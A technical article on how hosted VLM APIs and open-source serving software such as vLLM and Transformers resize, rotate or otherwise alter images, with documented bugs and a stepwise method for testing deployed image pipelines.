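Anthropic now rejects some oversized images. If a screenshot returned to the company's current computer-use or browser-use tools exceeds the model's limits, the request fails with an error message. The developer then has to shrink the screenshot, and so knows its size.

The release notes date these tools to 19 August 2026. On Anthropic's own API, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 don't accept the earlier computer-use tool, so developers who upgrade have to switch to the current ones. Opus 5.5 still works with the earlier tool on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models. Since the documentation describes rejection only for the current tools, Opus 5.5 probably rejects our screenshot on Anthropic's API but silently shrinks it on Bedrock.

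The API still shrinks other images by default, but a developer can mark an image to get an error instead. The error message gives the image's dimensions and the largest size that would fit. Suppose a company reads screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels with a high-resolution Claude model, which accepts them unchanged, and then moves to a standard-tier model to save money. If the company had marked its screenshots, the first request would fail; otherwise, the service would shrink every screenshot to 1456 × 819 and the company might not notice.

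The option protects only the image's size. The service still pads the image, converts its format and corrects its orientation. The option also can't protect PDF pages, because Anthropic converts them to images at a size the customer doesn't control.

If a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, the API also applies a stricter size limit to all of them, and Anthropic advises keeping each side to 3,000 pixels or less. Screenshots from earlier steps count toward the total if the agent sends them again. An agent that resends them and adds one of our 3840-pixel screenshots per step as an ordinary image could work for 20 steps and fail on the 21st, so tests on shorter tasks would not reveal the problem.

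File size limits can change images indirectly. The Claude API accepts images up to 10 MB, but Bedrock accepts only 5 MB. Both limits apply to the file after it is encoded as text, which makes it about a third larger, so the original file can be only about 3.75 MB on Bedrock. A developer who moves to Bedrock may have to compress large screenshots as JPEGs, which may damage small coloured text as described earlier.

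### The effect of a detail setting on accuracy

The published rules don't show how much a smaller image harms the answers. In July 2026, OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models, tested five models on the 1,730 multiple-choice questions of MMMU-Pro Vision. Pola, in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, reports the accuracy of each on low and auto:

| Model | Low | Auto | Difference (points) |
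|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 79.0% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1% | 55.8% | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 57.5% | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 80.1% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 78.4% | 2.9 |

Each model answered the questions once per setting. The differences for the three OpenAI models are much too large to be due to chance, but the 2.2-point difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash is less certain. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% margin of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the difference. Pairing the answers would narrow the margin, and the difference would be significant if fewer than about 22% of the scores changed between runs, but Pola doesn't report how many did. Pola also dismisses slightly smaller movements, of 1 to 2 points, as noise in a related comparison.

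The "low" setting reduces images much more on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini models, so the table doesn't establish that Gemini models cope better with small images. One of the test images, an engineering drawing of 2239 × 1279 pixels, needs 2,800 patches on GPT-5.5's auto setting and 160 on low, a factor of 17.5. Google's published maximums fall only from 1,120 tokens to 280, a factor of 4. A fair comparison would require sending the models images of the same size.

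Most of the loss probably comes from missing detail. Pola classifies 76% of the images as mainly text and 19% as screenshots. In the engineering drawing, the four possible answers differ only in the positions of thin lines, which blur together in a 512-pixel thumbnail. GPT-5.5 chose the right answer on the auto setting and a wrong one on low. Pola broke down the Gemini results by type of image, and the clearest gain was on charts, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 78.6% to 91.7%.

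More reasoning did little to make up for the lost detail. GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 1,180 reasoning tokens per question on low, compared with 730 on auto, but when OpenRouter restricted the model's reasoning on low, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The extra reasoning made low more expensive than auto, at 5.1 cents per question instead of 4.5, because OpenAI charges more for output than for image input. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used slightly fewer reasoning tokens on low and cost less.

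OpenRouter has a commercial interest in how people use models, but its main advice, to keep images sharp and limit reasoning, would reduce its customers' bills. The evidence is more limited by coming from one run by one company on one benchmark, and it needs an independent repeat. The resolution experiments described earlier had similar results, especially for reading text, but they didn't test these providers' settings. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since July.

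### What the documentation leaves out

Anthropic publishes code that calculates the resized image's dimensions, and OpenAI describes its calculation step by step. Neither company says which interpolation rule its servers use or whether they smooth the image before resizing it, although both choices affect the pixels. Google's page doesn't cover this either. A customer can avoid this uncertainty by shrinking the image to a size that the service won't change, because the customer's own software then does all the resampling.

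Anthropic has some evidence that the choice of resizing rule matters little for clicking. In its internal tests, Pillow's Lanczos resizing, the macOS tool sips and other common methods gave "identical results". This is one of the few such tests on current VLMs, but Anthropic doesn't report click counts or success rates. The averages could be equal even if individual clicks changed. Buttons are also much larger than decimal points, so the finding is weak evidence about reading receipts.

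OpenAI's guide also doesn't explain whether its servers apply a photograph's orientation flag before discarding it. OpenAI warns that its models don't process metadata and may misread rotated text. Rotating the pixels before sending the photograph, as suggested earlier, avoids the problem.

The October version of OpenAI's sizing table has no row for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, which the company released in September. OpenAI notes that models outside the table may have different limits.

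The published rules can also change without notice. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Images and vision* described low as a 512 × 512 image for every model and gave GPT-5.4 mini a budget of 1,536 patches on high. With that budget, our screenshot would shrink to 1649 × 928 on high. Under the October version, it would be 2048 × 1152 for the same model on both high and low. OpenAI's changelog doesn't list this difference.

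Either the service changed or one of the descriptions was wrong, and outside measurements suggest both. In OpenRouter's July test, GPT-5.4 mini was cheaper and less accurate on the low setting than on auto. That fits the June rules but not the October ones, under which low should give an image at least as large as auto does. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI changed the model's low setting between July and October. If so, the screenshots of a company that used low throughout would have grown from 512 to 2,048 pixels wide without any change to its code.

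The June description was probably already wrong for GPT-5.2. In *[Responses API] GPT 5 ignores the detail parameter on image inputs* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer sent a 3000 × 2000 image to several models on 11 June and worked out the number of patches from the tokens charged. GPT-5.2 used 2,752 patches through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, far more than the 1,536 in the June guide. The October rule gives exactly 2,752, because it shrinks the image to 2048 × 1365, which needs 64 × 43 patches.

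In the same measurements, the image used 2,400 patches through the Responses API and 2,243 through the older Chat Completions API for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The servers may have resized the image differently, or the two interfaces may only have counted tokens differently. Token counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the tester would also have to compare the models' answers.

Other customers have reported that OpenAI's low setting had no effect. The customer who started the same thread found that low had worked just after GPT-5's release, but that overnight the model had begun to use as many tokens on low as on high. In *Responses API*, another forum user, _j, complained that some patch-based models accepted the low setting but processed the full image anyway. Someone who replied had reproduced the problem and passed it to OpenAI. The current guide lists this as normal behaviour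 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose detail settings all have the same limits. These reports come from individual users, but anyone with an account could have checked them by sending the same image once on low and once on high.

Hosted services can also have faults that users couldn't predict from the sizing rules. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed what it called a small bug in the model's image encoder. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that some image tasks might improve. An operator who had measured GPT-5.4's accuracy in its first week had good reason to measure it again, because the old results came from the faulty version.

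OpenAI gave different advice after a second fault. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded their understanding of images, including in computer use. In its changelog, OpenAI recommends that customers who send images rerun their evaluations and retry affected tasks. It doesn't describe the bug or say how much performance dropped, so only customers who had kept their images and the earlier answers could measure how much it had affected them.

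## Faults found in open-source serving software

Because the code of open-source serving software is public, users can often find the exact line that mishandles an image. A single bug report or developer's note can prove that a fault occurred in real software, but even a large collection can't show how common such faults are, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. These reports also rarely measure how many answers changed.

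### Sideways photographs in vLLM

On 17 June 2026, Red Hat added three image-handling faults in the serving program vLLM to the public catalogue of security flaws as *CVE-2026-12491* (2026). The OSV database lists 23 affected releases, from version 0.11.0 to 0.23.0.

The first fault left upright phone photographs sideways. According to vLLM's source code, the program opened each file with Pillow and checked its colour format. Pillow opens an ordinary JPEG as RGB, the format vLLM uses, so vLLM passed the image on unchanged. Pillow has a function that reads the orientation flag and rotates the pixels to match, but vLLM didn't call it. The person who reported the fault found a vLLM function that could rotate images, but only the project's tests seemed to use it.

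The second fault affected PNG files, which can record transparency in two ways. Some store an opacity value for every pixel, and vLLM correctly placed these images over a solid background. Others use a separate list, called tRNS, to mark particular colours as fully or partly transparent, but vLLM ignored this list.

Suppose an accounting program saves a receipt as a PNG with a faint "COPY" watermark near the total, stored as black at 5% opacity. A photo viewer mixes 5% black with 95% white and shows a very pale grey, about 242 on a 0–255 scale. vLLM dropped the opacity, so the model would have received solid black letters, which might overlap the digits of the total.

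OSV attributes this to Pillow's colour conversion, which is correct for greyscale and palette-based PNGs. If a PNG was already in RGB, vLLM returned it before reaching the conversion, but the result was the same.

The third fault was that vLLM read only the first frame of an animated GIF or PNG. A recording of a progress bar could therefore reach the model as a still image of the bar at 0%.

None of these faults caused an error message, because the code always produced a valid picture. A sideways photograph has the right number of colour channels and an acceptable size, and it can even need the same number of visual tokens. If each token covers 28 × 28 pixels and there is no size limit, our receipt needs 15,552 tokens both upright (108 × 144) and sideways (144 × 108). An operator who watched only for crashes or changes in token count would have seen nothing unusual.

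Comparing vLLM with a reference pipeline might not have revealed the problem, because Hugging Face's example code also doesn't apply the orientation flag. A team that used this code as its reference would have given the model the same sideways receipt in both systems and got matching results. To catch the fault, the team would have had to compare the model's input with what a person sees.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), the official vulnerability record, gives a severity score of 4.8 out of 10. The score measures the security risk that someone could exploit a difference between the picture a person sees and the one the model processes, so it is a poor guide to reliability. The difficulty of an attack lowers the score, but an ordinary customer can trigger the first fault by uploading a portrait photograph. OSV does not report a measured effect on answers. The effect would depend on how many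 images carry an orientation flag and whether the upload form has already rotated them.

The repaired vLLM code applies the orientation flag and checks for both kinds of transparency. If the orientation step fails, the code suppresses the error and continues with the original pixels. This prevents a damaged flag from blocking a customer's request, but the photograph may still reach the model sideways. The new orientation and transparency functions don't read the later frames of an animation, so operators should test the handling of those frames separately.

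Installing the fix can also break an application that had worked around the fault. Suppose an upload form rotated a photo of a receipt upright but left the orientation flag in the file. Older versions of vLLM ignored the flag, so the model received the receipt upright. The fixed version applies the flag, which rotates the image another 90°, so the model receives it sideways.

### Faults that stop the program

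Users notice a fault much sooner if it causes an error. In *Mistral-small 4*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user couldn't start Mistral Small 4 with vLLM 0.23.0, one of the releases that ignored orientation flags. The error message showed that the image processor had failed on a 1540 × 1540 pixel image. The model started normally when the user turned off image input.

An automated reply on the forum blamed a wrong setting in vLLM's call to the image processor and listed versions 0.22.1 and 0.23.0 as affected. If that is right, users noticed the crash within two releases, whereas the orientation fault persisted through 23 releases.

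The number of bug reports is a poor measure of how common different faults are, partly because some faults are harder to recognize than others. Almost everyone affected by a crash knows something is wrong. A customer who receives a wrong total from a sideways receipt will probably blame the model rather than the serving software, if they notice the mistake at all.

Starting a server successfully is a weak test of its image processing. A test picture with no orientation flag can reveal a crash in the image processor, but not whether the software ignores such flags.

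### A renamed setting in SmolVLM

SmolVLM is a family of small models that can process video as well as still images. Its preprocessing code resizes video frames. While reorganising this code, Hugging Face's developers introduced a fault that made it use the wrong interpolation rule.

Hugging Face's *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor* attributes the fault to a mismatched setting name. The reorganised code passed the interpolation rule to the resizing function as "resample", but the function still expected "interpolation". Python normally stops with an error when a function receives a setting it doesn't recognise. This function had a catch-all for additional settings, so it ignored "resample" and used its default rule, bilinear. The developers had intended it to use bicubic as a substitute for Lanczos.

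A catch-all parameter is convenient when the same code calls the resizing functions of many models, because each function can ignore the settings it doesn't need. But the function then also ignores any setting with the wrong name. Someone who checked SmolVLM's settings would have found the intended interpolation rule and had no reason to suspect a problem.

Hugging Face reports that the fault changed the model's input values by about 0.36. SmolVLM normalises pixels with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the values run from −1 to 1. A difference of 0.36 therefore equals 0.36 × 0.5 × 255, or about 46 brightness levels. In the earlier example with four pixels, bilinear gave 125 and bicubic gave 120, a difference of 5 levels, or 0.04 on SmolVLM's scale.

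The developers don't specify whether 0.36 was the largest difference or the average. It was probably the largest, because an average difference of 46 levels would be obvious in most video frames, and two smooth interpolation rules rarely differ so much. They also don't report how they noticed the fault or whether any answers changed. Since they give a figure, someone probably compared the input values directly, which can reveal a fault even when the model's answers look reasonable.

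The developers fixed the fault by renaming the function's setting to "resample" and adding a step that translates Pillow's numerical interpolation codes into their torchvision equivalents.

### New defaults

Developers also change preprocessing deliberately. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running models, has two versions of the image processor for many older models, a slower one that uses Pillow and a faster one that uses torchvision.

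Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* once described fast image processors as "drop-in replacements" and announced that a future release would use them by default. The code change that added this announcement, *Fall back to slow image processor in ImageProcessingAuto*, also introduced warnings and made the library use the slow version when a model had no fast one.

A vLLM user running Gemma 3 quoted one of the warnings in the forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?*. Hugging Face planned to make the fast processor the default in version 4.52, even for models saved with the slow one, and expected "minor differences in outputs".

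The warning doesn't specify whether "outputs" means the pixel values from the image processor or the model's answers. The difference matters because, as the shift experiments showed, a barely visible change to an image can change an answer from yes to no. Neither the warning nor the current manual includes a measurement of the effect on answers. The controlled comparisons of preprocessing software described earlier don't provide one either, because they tested classifiers.

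The torchvision version is now the default. According to Hugging Face's manual, it can be up to 33 times as fast on batches of images already in PyTorch's format. The manual recommends the Pillow version to developers who need to reproduce a model's original numerical outputs exactly. Developers who follow the standard instructions for an older model may therefore get default preprocessing that differs slightly from the model's reference pipeline.

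For most older models, if a developer doesn't choose a version, Transformers uses torchvision where it is installed and Pillow where it isn't. The same code and model could therefore produce different pixel values on a laptop and a server. Choosing the version explicitly avoids this. Newer models have only the torchvision version.

Choosing a version of the image processor can be harder when another program loads it. A vLLM user running Gemma 3 asked on a forum how to select the fast version in a packaged installation. The forum's automated assistant first answered that vLLM didn't offer this setting directly. After another user suggested a general override option, the assistant agreed only that it might work.

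Fixing a small calculation error can also change a model's input. DepScope, a website that collects information about software changes, lists a correction to the resizing code for Janus, a model family in Transformers. The corrected code rounds to the nearest whole number instead of dropping everything after the decimal point, and the developers told users to expect "light numerical differences".

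Dropping the decimals from a calculated number can give the wrong integer because computers store many fractions inexactly. For example, Python calculates 0.29 × 100 as 28.999999999999996, which becomes 28 instead of 29. In resizing code, such an error could make an image one pixel too narrow.

An older version of vLLM had a function that encoded images as text so that programs could exchange them. By default, it first saved each image as a JPEG, and the compression could remove detail even from a lossless screenshot. The developers warned that version 0.15 would use PNG instead, and the later code does.

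A team that relied on this default and tested a model before and after the upgrade would have given it different images each time. If the second score was higher, the team might have credited other changes in vLLM when the improvement came from clearer text in the images.

In the warning about this change, the developers advised users who wanted to keep JPEG to specify a setting called "format", but the function's setting is named "image_format". Anyone who passed "format" directly to the function would have got an error, because the function accepted only the settings it defined. The same kind of mismatch went unnoticed in SmolVLM.

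### When two programs disagree

When a model gives different answers in two serving programs, different preprocessing is one possible cause. But users who report the problem often do not give enough information to identify the cause.

One vLLM user asked Qwen2-VL-7B to draw a box around a high five in a photograph. The model put opposite corners of the box at (529, 513) and (584, 605) when run in vLLM, and at (531, 516) and (581, 596) when run in Transformers. Qwen2-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so no edge moved by more than 0.9% of the picture's width or height. The overlap measure described earlier gives 4,000/5,060, or 0.79.

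The user also reports a second Transformers result, with corners at (536, 509) and (588, 602), and doesn't explain why it differs from the first. The two Transformers boxes overlap each other by only 0.69, while they overlap the vLLM box by 0.79 and 0.76. The programs may well process the image differently, but these figures can't establish that, because the two Transformers results differ from each other more than either differs from the vLLM result. The user would have needed to repeat the test several times in each program to show a difference between them.

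Pixel limits are one setting that can differ between programs. The user's script first loaded the picture with Qwen's own image code and set a maximum of 12,845,056 pixels (16,384 visual tokens). The serving software can then resize the picture again by its own rule. If both programs use the same limits, the second resize normally leaves the dimensions unchanged, because the first has already made each side a multiple of 28 pixels.

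Suppose instead that the serving software has a limit of 1,280 tokens. An image of 2,800 × 2,800 pixels needs 10,000 tokens and passes through the first program at full size. The serving software then shrinks it to 980 × 980 pixels, or 1,225 tokens. An operator who checks only the first limit would think the model received about eight times as many pixels as it did.

### Causes outside preprocessing

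The text around an image can also affect how well a model reads it. In *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, a forum user reported that InternVL3 read text significantly worse in vLLM than in LMDeploy, another serving program. The user kept the settings as similar as possible but gave no scores.

The forum's automated assistant attributed an earlier discrepancy of this kind to an incorrect chat template, the format software uses to combine the user's question with instructions and markers before sending them to the model. A faulty template can make a model perform badly even if its image input is correct. The assistant said the model's developers had since fixed the template.

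That doesn't explain this user's result, because they had already downloaded the corrected template. The assistant's account of the earlier case also needs to be checked independently. In the thread about fast image processors, the same assistant claimed that the processors were written in Rust, until a user pointed out that they were based on PyTorch. The cause of the poor InternVL3 result is still unknown, and it could be preprocessing.

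Calculations inside the model can also differ between programs. Serving software may offer several implementations of attention, which can add numbers in different orders and so cause the rounding differences described earlier. If two programs give the model identical input values but produce different answers, image preprocessing can't be the cause.

Prompt length can also matter, because a server that processes several prompts together may add filler tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The model is supposed to ignore this filler, but atbolsh's *Bug Report* reports that adding seven filler tokens before a prompt made an audio marker Gemma 4 Unified's most likely next token. Similar amounts of filler worked normally. The results were identical in two versions of Transformers, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

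A fault like this could mislead someone testing image sizes. Suppose a model produces 1,225 visual tokens for one version of a receipt and 1,260 for a slightly wider one. If the first prompt needs 42 filler tokens to match the longest prompt in its batch, the second needs only seven. If those seven filler tokens caused a wrong answer, the tester would probably blame the wider image.

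## How to test a deployed pipeline

Most of the faults described so far caused no error message, so a team that runs a VLM has to look for them. The steps below are ordered from least to most expensive. A few well-chosen images can show within minutes that photographs are reaching the model sideways, and it makes sense to find that out before paying to run the model on a thousand receipts.

### Record the pipeline

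The team first writes down everything that happens to an image between the user's device and the model. This includes the upload form's size limit and JPEG settings, the decoder, the treatment of orientation and transparency, the resizing rule, any crop or padding, the normalisation constants, and the version of each program. For a hosted model, it also includes the model's exact name, the interface and the detail setting. If the model's answers later change, the team needs this record to work out what else changed.

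The record should also include the test program's own processing steps. In their shift experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues first shrank any image larger than 1,024 pixels. Repeating the test on full-size receipts without that step would measure something different.

Some entries will stay blank for a hosted model. In *Preprocessing of hosted `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it`*, a thread on Google's developer forum, legion1 asked how the hosted version of an open Gemma 4 model resizes, pads and tiles images. Someone replied that the Gemini API doesn't expose the server's image processor or give it a separate version number, and recommended the public Gemma 4 documentation. When legion1 asked which token budget applied by default to a 256 × 256 PNG, nobody answered. The team should still list these unknowns, because they are the settings it has to test from outside.

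### Collect images as users send them

The test must use the original files, byte for byte. A re-saved copy may lack the orientation flag or have extra compression, so the test could miss faults that the original would trigger. Any labels or markers should go in a separate file. Feng and colleagues give similar advice to benchmark creators, who often publish only images with the markers already drawn in.

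A random sample can easily miss rare kinds of file. If 1% of uploads are transparent PNGs, the team needs 299 random images for a 95% chance of getting even one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.95). It is better to collect the awkward kinds deliberately:

- phone photographs taken in every orientation
- PNGs with each of the two kinds of transparency
- images above the provider's size limit, and pairs just either side of a token boundary
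- files that have passed through a messaging app or several rounds of saving

The results then have to be weighted by how common each kind of image is. Suppose 30% of uploads are portrait phone photographs, 1% are transparent PNGs and 69% are everything else, and new software changes the answers for 4% of the photographs, 50% of the PNGs and 2% of the rest. The overall answer-change rate is 0.30 × 4% + 0.01 × 50% + 0.69 × 2%, or about 3.1%. A test with equal numbers of each kind and no weighting would give 18.7%.

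### Compare the pixel arrays

A team that runs its own serving software can save the array that the software passes to the model, save the reference pipeline's array for the same image, and subtract one from the other. If the arrays are identical, the change in preprocessing can't affect the answer for that image. This is stronger evidence than any number of unchanged answers, and the team doesn't have to run the model to get it.

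If the arrays differ, the pattern helps to identify the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The dimensions differ | Orientation, size limit or rounding to whole tokens |
| The arrays match after a sideways or vertical shift | Crop or padding |
| The differences are largest along the edges of letters | Interpolation rule or smoothing |
| The difference depends on a pixel's colour but not its position | Colour order or normalisation constants |
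| Small differences appear in 8 × 8 blocks | An extra JPEG save |

The team should look at the largest difference as well as the average. If a decimal point 10 pixels square disappears from our 952 by 1,269 receipt, those 100 pixels change by up to 255 levels, but the average change over the whole image is at most about 0.02 levels.

Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, is a poor measure for raw pixels. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, but unrelated images also score highly because pixel values are never negative. For example, two arrays of random values between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75.

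Arrays can match and still be wrong, since the reference pipeline may have the same fault, as vLLM's sideways photographs showed. Someone should turn a few arrays back into pictures and look at them next to the originals.

vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) shows why it pays to make this comparison early. It concerns a router, a program that examines each request and decides which model should handle it. The router used a small model to turn images into vectors and match them to labels. In a test with 11 images and 21 labels, it ranked the wrong field highest for nine of the images. Medical X-rays, for example, scored closer to labels about semiconductors than to medical ones.

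The developers first suspected that the small model was too weak. They tried several alternatives, which all scored 10 out of 10, but so did the original model when they loaded it through its reference pipeline. The problem was three faults in the software around the model.

One fault was in the router's version of the model's calculations. The other two were in preprocessing. The router resized images with a simpler rule than the reference pipeline, and it skipped part of the normalisation. Each value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, should have become (x − 0.5)/0.5. White is 1 either way, but black stayed at 0, which normally means mid-grey, instead of becoming −1, so the black print on our receipt would have reached the model as grey.

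### Send probe images to a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model can't save the array, but they can send a picture with a question whose answer depends on how the service handled the file. The following five probes cover the most damaging faults:

| Probe image | Expected answer | What other answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, triangle, square and star clockwise from top left, saved sideways with an orientation flag | The circle is at top left | Triangle: the service ignored the flag. Star: something rotated the picture twice |
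| Transparent PNG with a black 17, a white 52 and a fully transparent red 94 | Only 17 is visible | Only 52: black background. All three: the service ignored transparency |
| A large red square | Red | Blue: wrong colour order |
| Rows of random digits from 40 pixels tall to 6 | Correct down to the expected row | Fewer rows: the service shrank the picture more than expected |
| Crosses at known positions | The known positions | See below |

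The orientation probe uses shapes because a colour swap could be mistaken for a rotation. If the corners were red, green, blue and yellow, clockwise from top left, the top left corner would look blue whether the service had swapped red and blue or rotated the picture 180 degrees. The transparency probe needs two versions, one for each kind of PNG transparency, because vLLM handled only one of them correctly.

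The position probe needs at least two crosses in each direction. Suppose two crosses are 400 and 3,600 pixels from the left edge of our 3,840-pixel screenshot. If the converted answers are 384 and 3,584, the error is a constant 16 pixels, which suggests a crop. If they are 371 and 3,343, the error grows with distance from the left edge, which suggests that the code used the wrong width when converting.

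The team can also check the image size against the number of tokens the provider charges for. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the count a provider reports for a text prompt with a count made locally. Five of the nine services it checked through OpenRouter reported extra tokens, a sign that the provider had added hidden instructions. These would also distort a count of visual tokens, so the team can send the same question with and without the image and subtract one count from the other. For our receipt on Claude's standard tier, the difference should be about 34 × 46 = 1,564 tokens.

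Each probe also needs a plain copy, which is the same picture saved as a small, upright, opaque file. If the model gets the plain copy wrong, it can't do the task, and you can't use its answer to the probe to judge preprocessing. This can happen even with simple pictures. Feng and colleagues found that changing only the style of the markers on an image changed a model's accuracy by up to 21 points. Large shapes and several repeats make the probes more dependable.

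Probes find only gross faults. No question about a circle will reveal that a provider has replaced bicubic resizing with bilinear.

### Set limits, then run the behavioural test

The next step is the paired test described earlier, with a second run of the reference pipeline to measure the noise floor. Testing 1,000 receipts takes 3,000 requests: two runs of the reference pipeline and one of the new one. At the 4.5 cents per question that Pola reported for GPT-5.5 on its auto setting, this would cost $135. Receipts probably need less reasoning than those exam-style questions, so the cost may be lower.

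The team should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. For receipts, reasonable limits might be that every probe passes, the test rules out an accuracy loss of more than 1 point, and no more than 0.5% of totals go from right to wrong beyond the noise floor. The last limit depends on how serious a mistake would be. At 100,000 receipts a day, 0.5% means up to 500 new wrong totals daily.

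Some public tests of hosted models set their thresholds in advance. *Token Arena* (2026) compares a provider's output probabilities on 1,024 text prompts with those of the model developer's own service. It labels a score of at least 99.5 "faithful", 95 to 99.5 "drifted" and anything lower "quantized or modified". The same thresholds apply to every provider, but an operator can't tell from a score of 97 how many receipts will be misread, so a threshold based on the model's answers is more useful.

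If the hosted model is openly published, the team can run its own reference pipeline for comparison. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends collecting repeated samples from each provider and from a reference implementation before claiming that two providers serve the same model. For a closed model, the best available reference is the same service, given images the team has already prepared to fit the service's limits.

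### Swap one step at a time

If the test fails, the team can look for the cause by starting from the reference pipeline and replacing one step, such as the decoder, then restoring it before replacing the next. It can test only the items whose answers changed. With 90 such items and five steps, this takes 450 requests instead of 5,000, although each request needs a few repeats to distinguish the cause from noise.

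The first thing to establish is whether the fault lies in preprocessing at all. The router's developers did this by comparing the vectors that three combinations of software produced from one passport image:

| Preprocessing | Model code |
|---|---|
| Reference | Reference |
| Reference | Deployed |
| Deployed | Deployed |

The first two combinations differ only in the model code, and the last two only in preprocessing. The cosine similarity for the preprocessing comparison rose from 0.990 to 0.9999 after the developers replaced the resizing software. Cosine similarity works better here than on raw pixels because these vectors are the model's output and can contain negative values.

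Differences in the text around the image can also look like a preprocessing fault. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, with a local copy. Two of the services appeared to use an older chat template, which probably explained much of their divergence. It is quick to check that both systems send the same text, so the team should do this before replacing any image software.

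Changing one step at a time can mislead when two faults hide each other. In the earlier example, the upload form rotated the receipt but kept its orientation flag. Repairing only the server turned the receipt sideways, which made the repair look like the fault, and repairing only the form would have changed nothing. The team therefore also has to test the pipeline with both repairs in place.

### Repeat after every update

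An update to any program in the record can change the pixels, so each update calls for another array comparison or set of probes, followed by the behavioural test if anything differs. The team may not know when a hosted model has been updated, so it can test daily. Sending the five probes and their plain copies five times a day takes only 50 small requests, but a fault like the bug in GPT-6 Sol's image encoding might not affect such simple pictures. Adding a few dozen real receipts with known totals would help.

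Requests spread through the day are more likely than a single batch to catch a provider switching between servers, numerical formats or routes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking hosted models with text, accounts for such switches. Its stated scope excludes image preprocessing, so a provider that passes could still send the model incorrectly rotated images.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

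Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes a test of this kind for companies that host them. It released this verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores from some services. Wrong sampling settings caused many of these scores, but further tests showed widespread differences between other companies' services and Moonshot's own.

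The verifier has six parts. The first checks that the service enforces the required settings, and a vendor must pass it before starting the rest. To pass, the service should reject every forbidden setting, accept every default and have no failed requests, according to *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, EvalScope's manual page for a program that runs this check. The check counts failed requests separately so that an unreliable service can't pass by accident.

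Two of the five parts test images. OCRBench is a five-minute check that the image pipeline works, and MMMU Pro tests vision preprocessing on more varied pictures. Moonshot's own service scored 91.0 on OCRBench and 78.8 on the vision version of MMMU Pro, the scores vendors are meant to match. The other three parts cover long answers, tool calls and programming. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours.

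The verifier is well suited to finding large faults. A service that shrank every image to a thumbnail would probably miss 78.8 by a wide margin, judging by the 13.8 points that GPT-5.5 lost on its low setting in the same benchmark. Small faults are much harder to see in a total. The benchmark has 1,730 questions, so the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.788 × 0.212/1,730) = 0.019, or about ±1.9 points

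This margin treats the questions as a random sample. Two runs on the same questions usually differ by less, but the totals alone don't show how much less.

A fault that made every answer wrong for 1% of the images would lower the score by only about 0.8 points. A vendor could even match Moonshot's score of 78.8 exactly while getting 100 questions wrong that Moonshot's service got right and 100 others right that Moonshot's service got wrong. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found this kind of cancellation with small image shifts, where 694 answers switched between right and wrong in one direction and 618 in the other, a net change of only 76.

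A matching total score is weak evidence that a vendor is serving the right model. NVIDIA's *kimi-k2.5* (2026), a page about the previous version of Kimi, lists 78.5 on MMMU-Pro and 92.3 on OCRBench, measured with the same verifier. Both scores are within 1.9 points of the K2.6 targets, though the MMMU-Pro settings may differ slightly between the two versions. A vendor that served K2.5 by mistake could therefore pass both image tests.

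Some preprocessing faults might not affect the score. Saxena and colleagues found that swapping colour channels didn't lower the MMMU-Pro scores of the open models they tested, and reading black text in OCRBench hardly depends on colour. Neither benchmark can show whether a pipeline ignores orientation flags unless the benchmark's image files contain them. A vendor should therefore use the probes as well.

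Comparing individual answers would be more sensitive. Kimi already publishes its own service's results for the tool-call test so that vendors can calculate how well theirs agree. It could do the same for the image tests, but it would have to include several runs, because the verifier uses a temperature of 1.0, so some answers will change by chance.

### Remedies and what they cost

Pinning versions means telling the installation software to use exact releases of the decoder, the resizing library and the serving program. For Hugging Face's change of image processor, setting `use_fast=False` keeps the old behaviour, according to the warning quoted in *What means “using a slow image processor?*. Pinning takes almost no effort at first, but the team stops receiving fixes, including the one for vLLM's sideways photographs. Nobody appears to have measured how many changed answers pinning prevents.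 The argument for it is that the pixels should stay the same if the software, settings and hardware do. Customers of a hosted model can pin only the software that runs on their own machines.

Using the same preprocessing library in testing and live service prevents preprocessing differences between the two. The best measurement comes from the router, where similarity was 0.9999 after the developers moved decoding and resizing into one place. vLLM also reports similarities of at least 0.9995 to the reference pipeline across 20 images. These figures compare vectors rather than a VLM's answers, and the developers published them before merging all the repairs.

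This mainly takes programming time, and it takes more when the live service can't use the reference pipeline's language and someone has to rewrite the code. For example, docs.rs' *llm-multimodal 1.7.0* documents a Rust library meant to match the output of Hugging Face's Python processors. The router's new resizing rule only approximates the reference rule, so a team should check any such rewrite by comparing pixel arrays. A fault in a shared library also affects every system that uses it, including the test, which then can't detect the fault.

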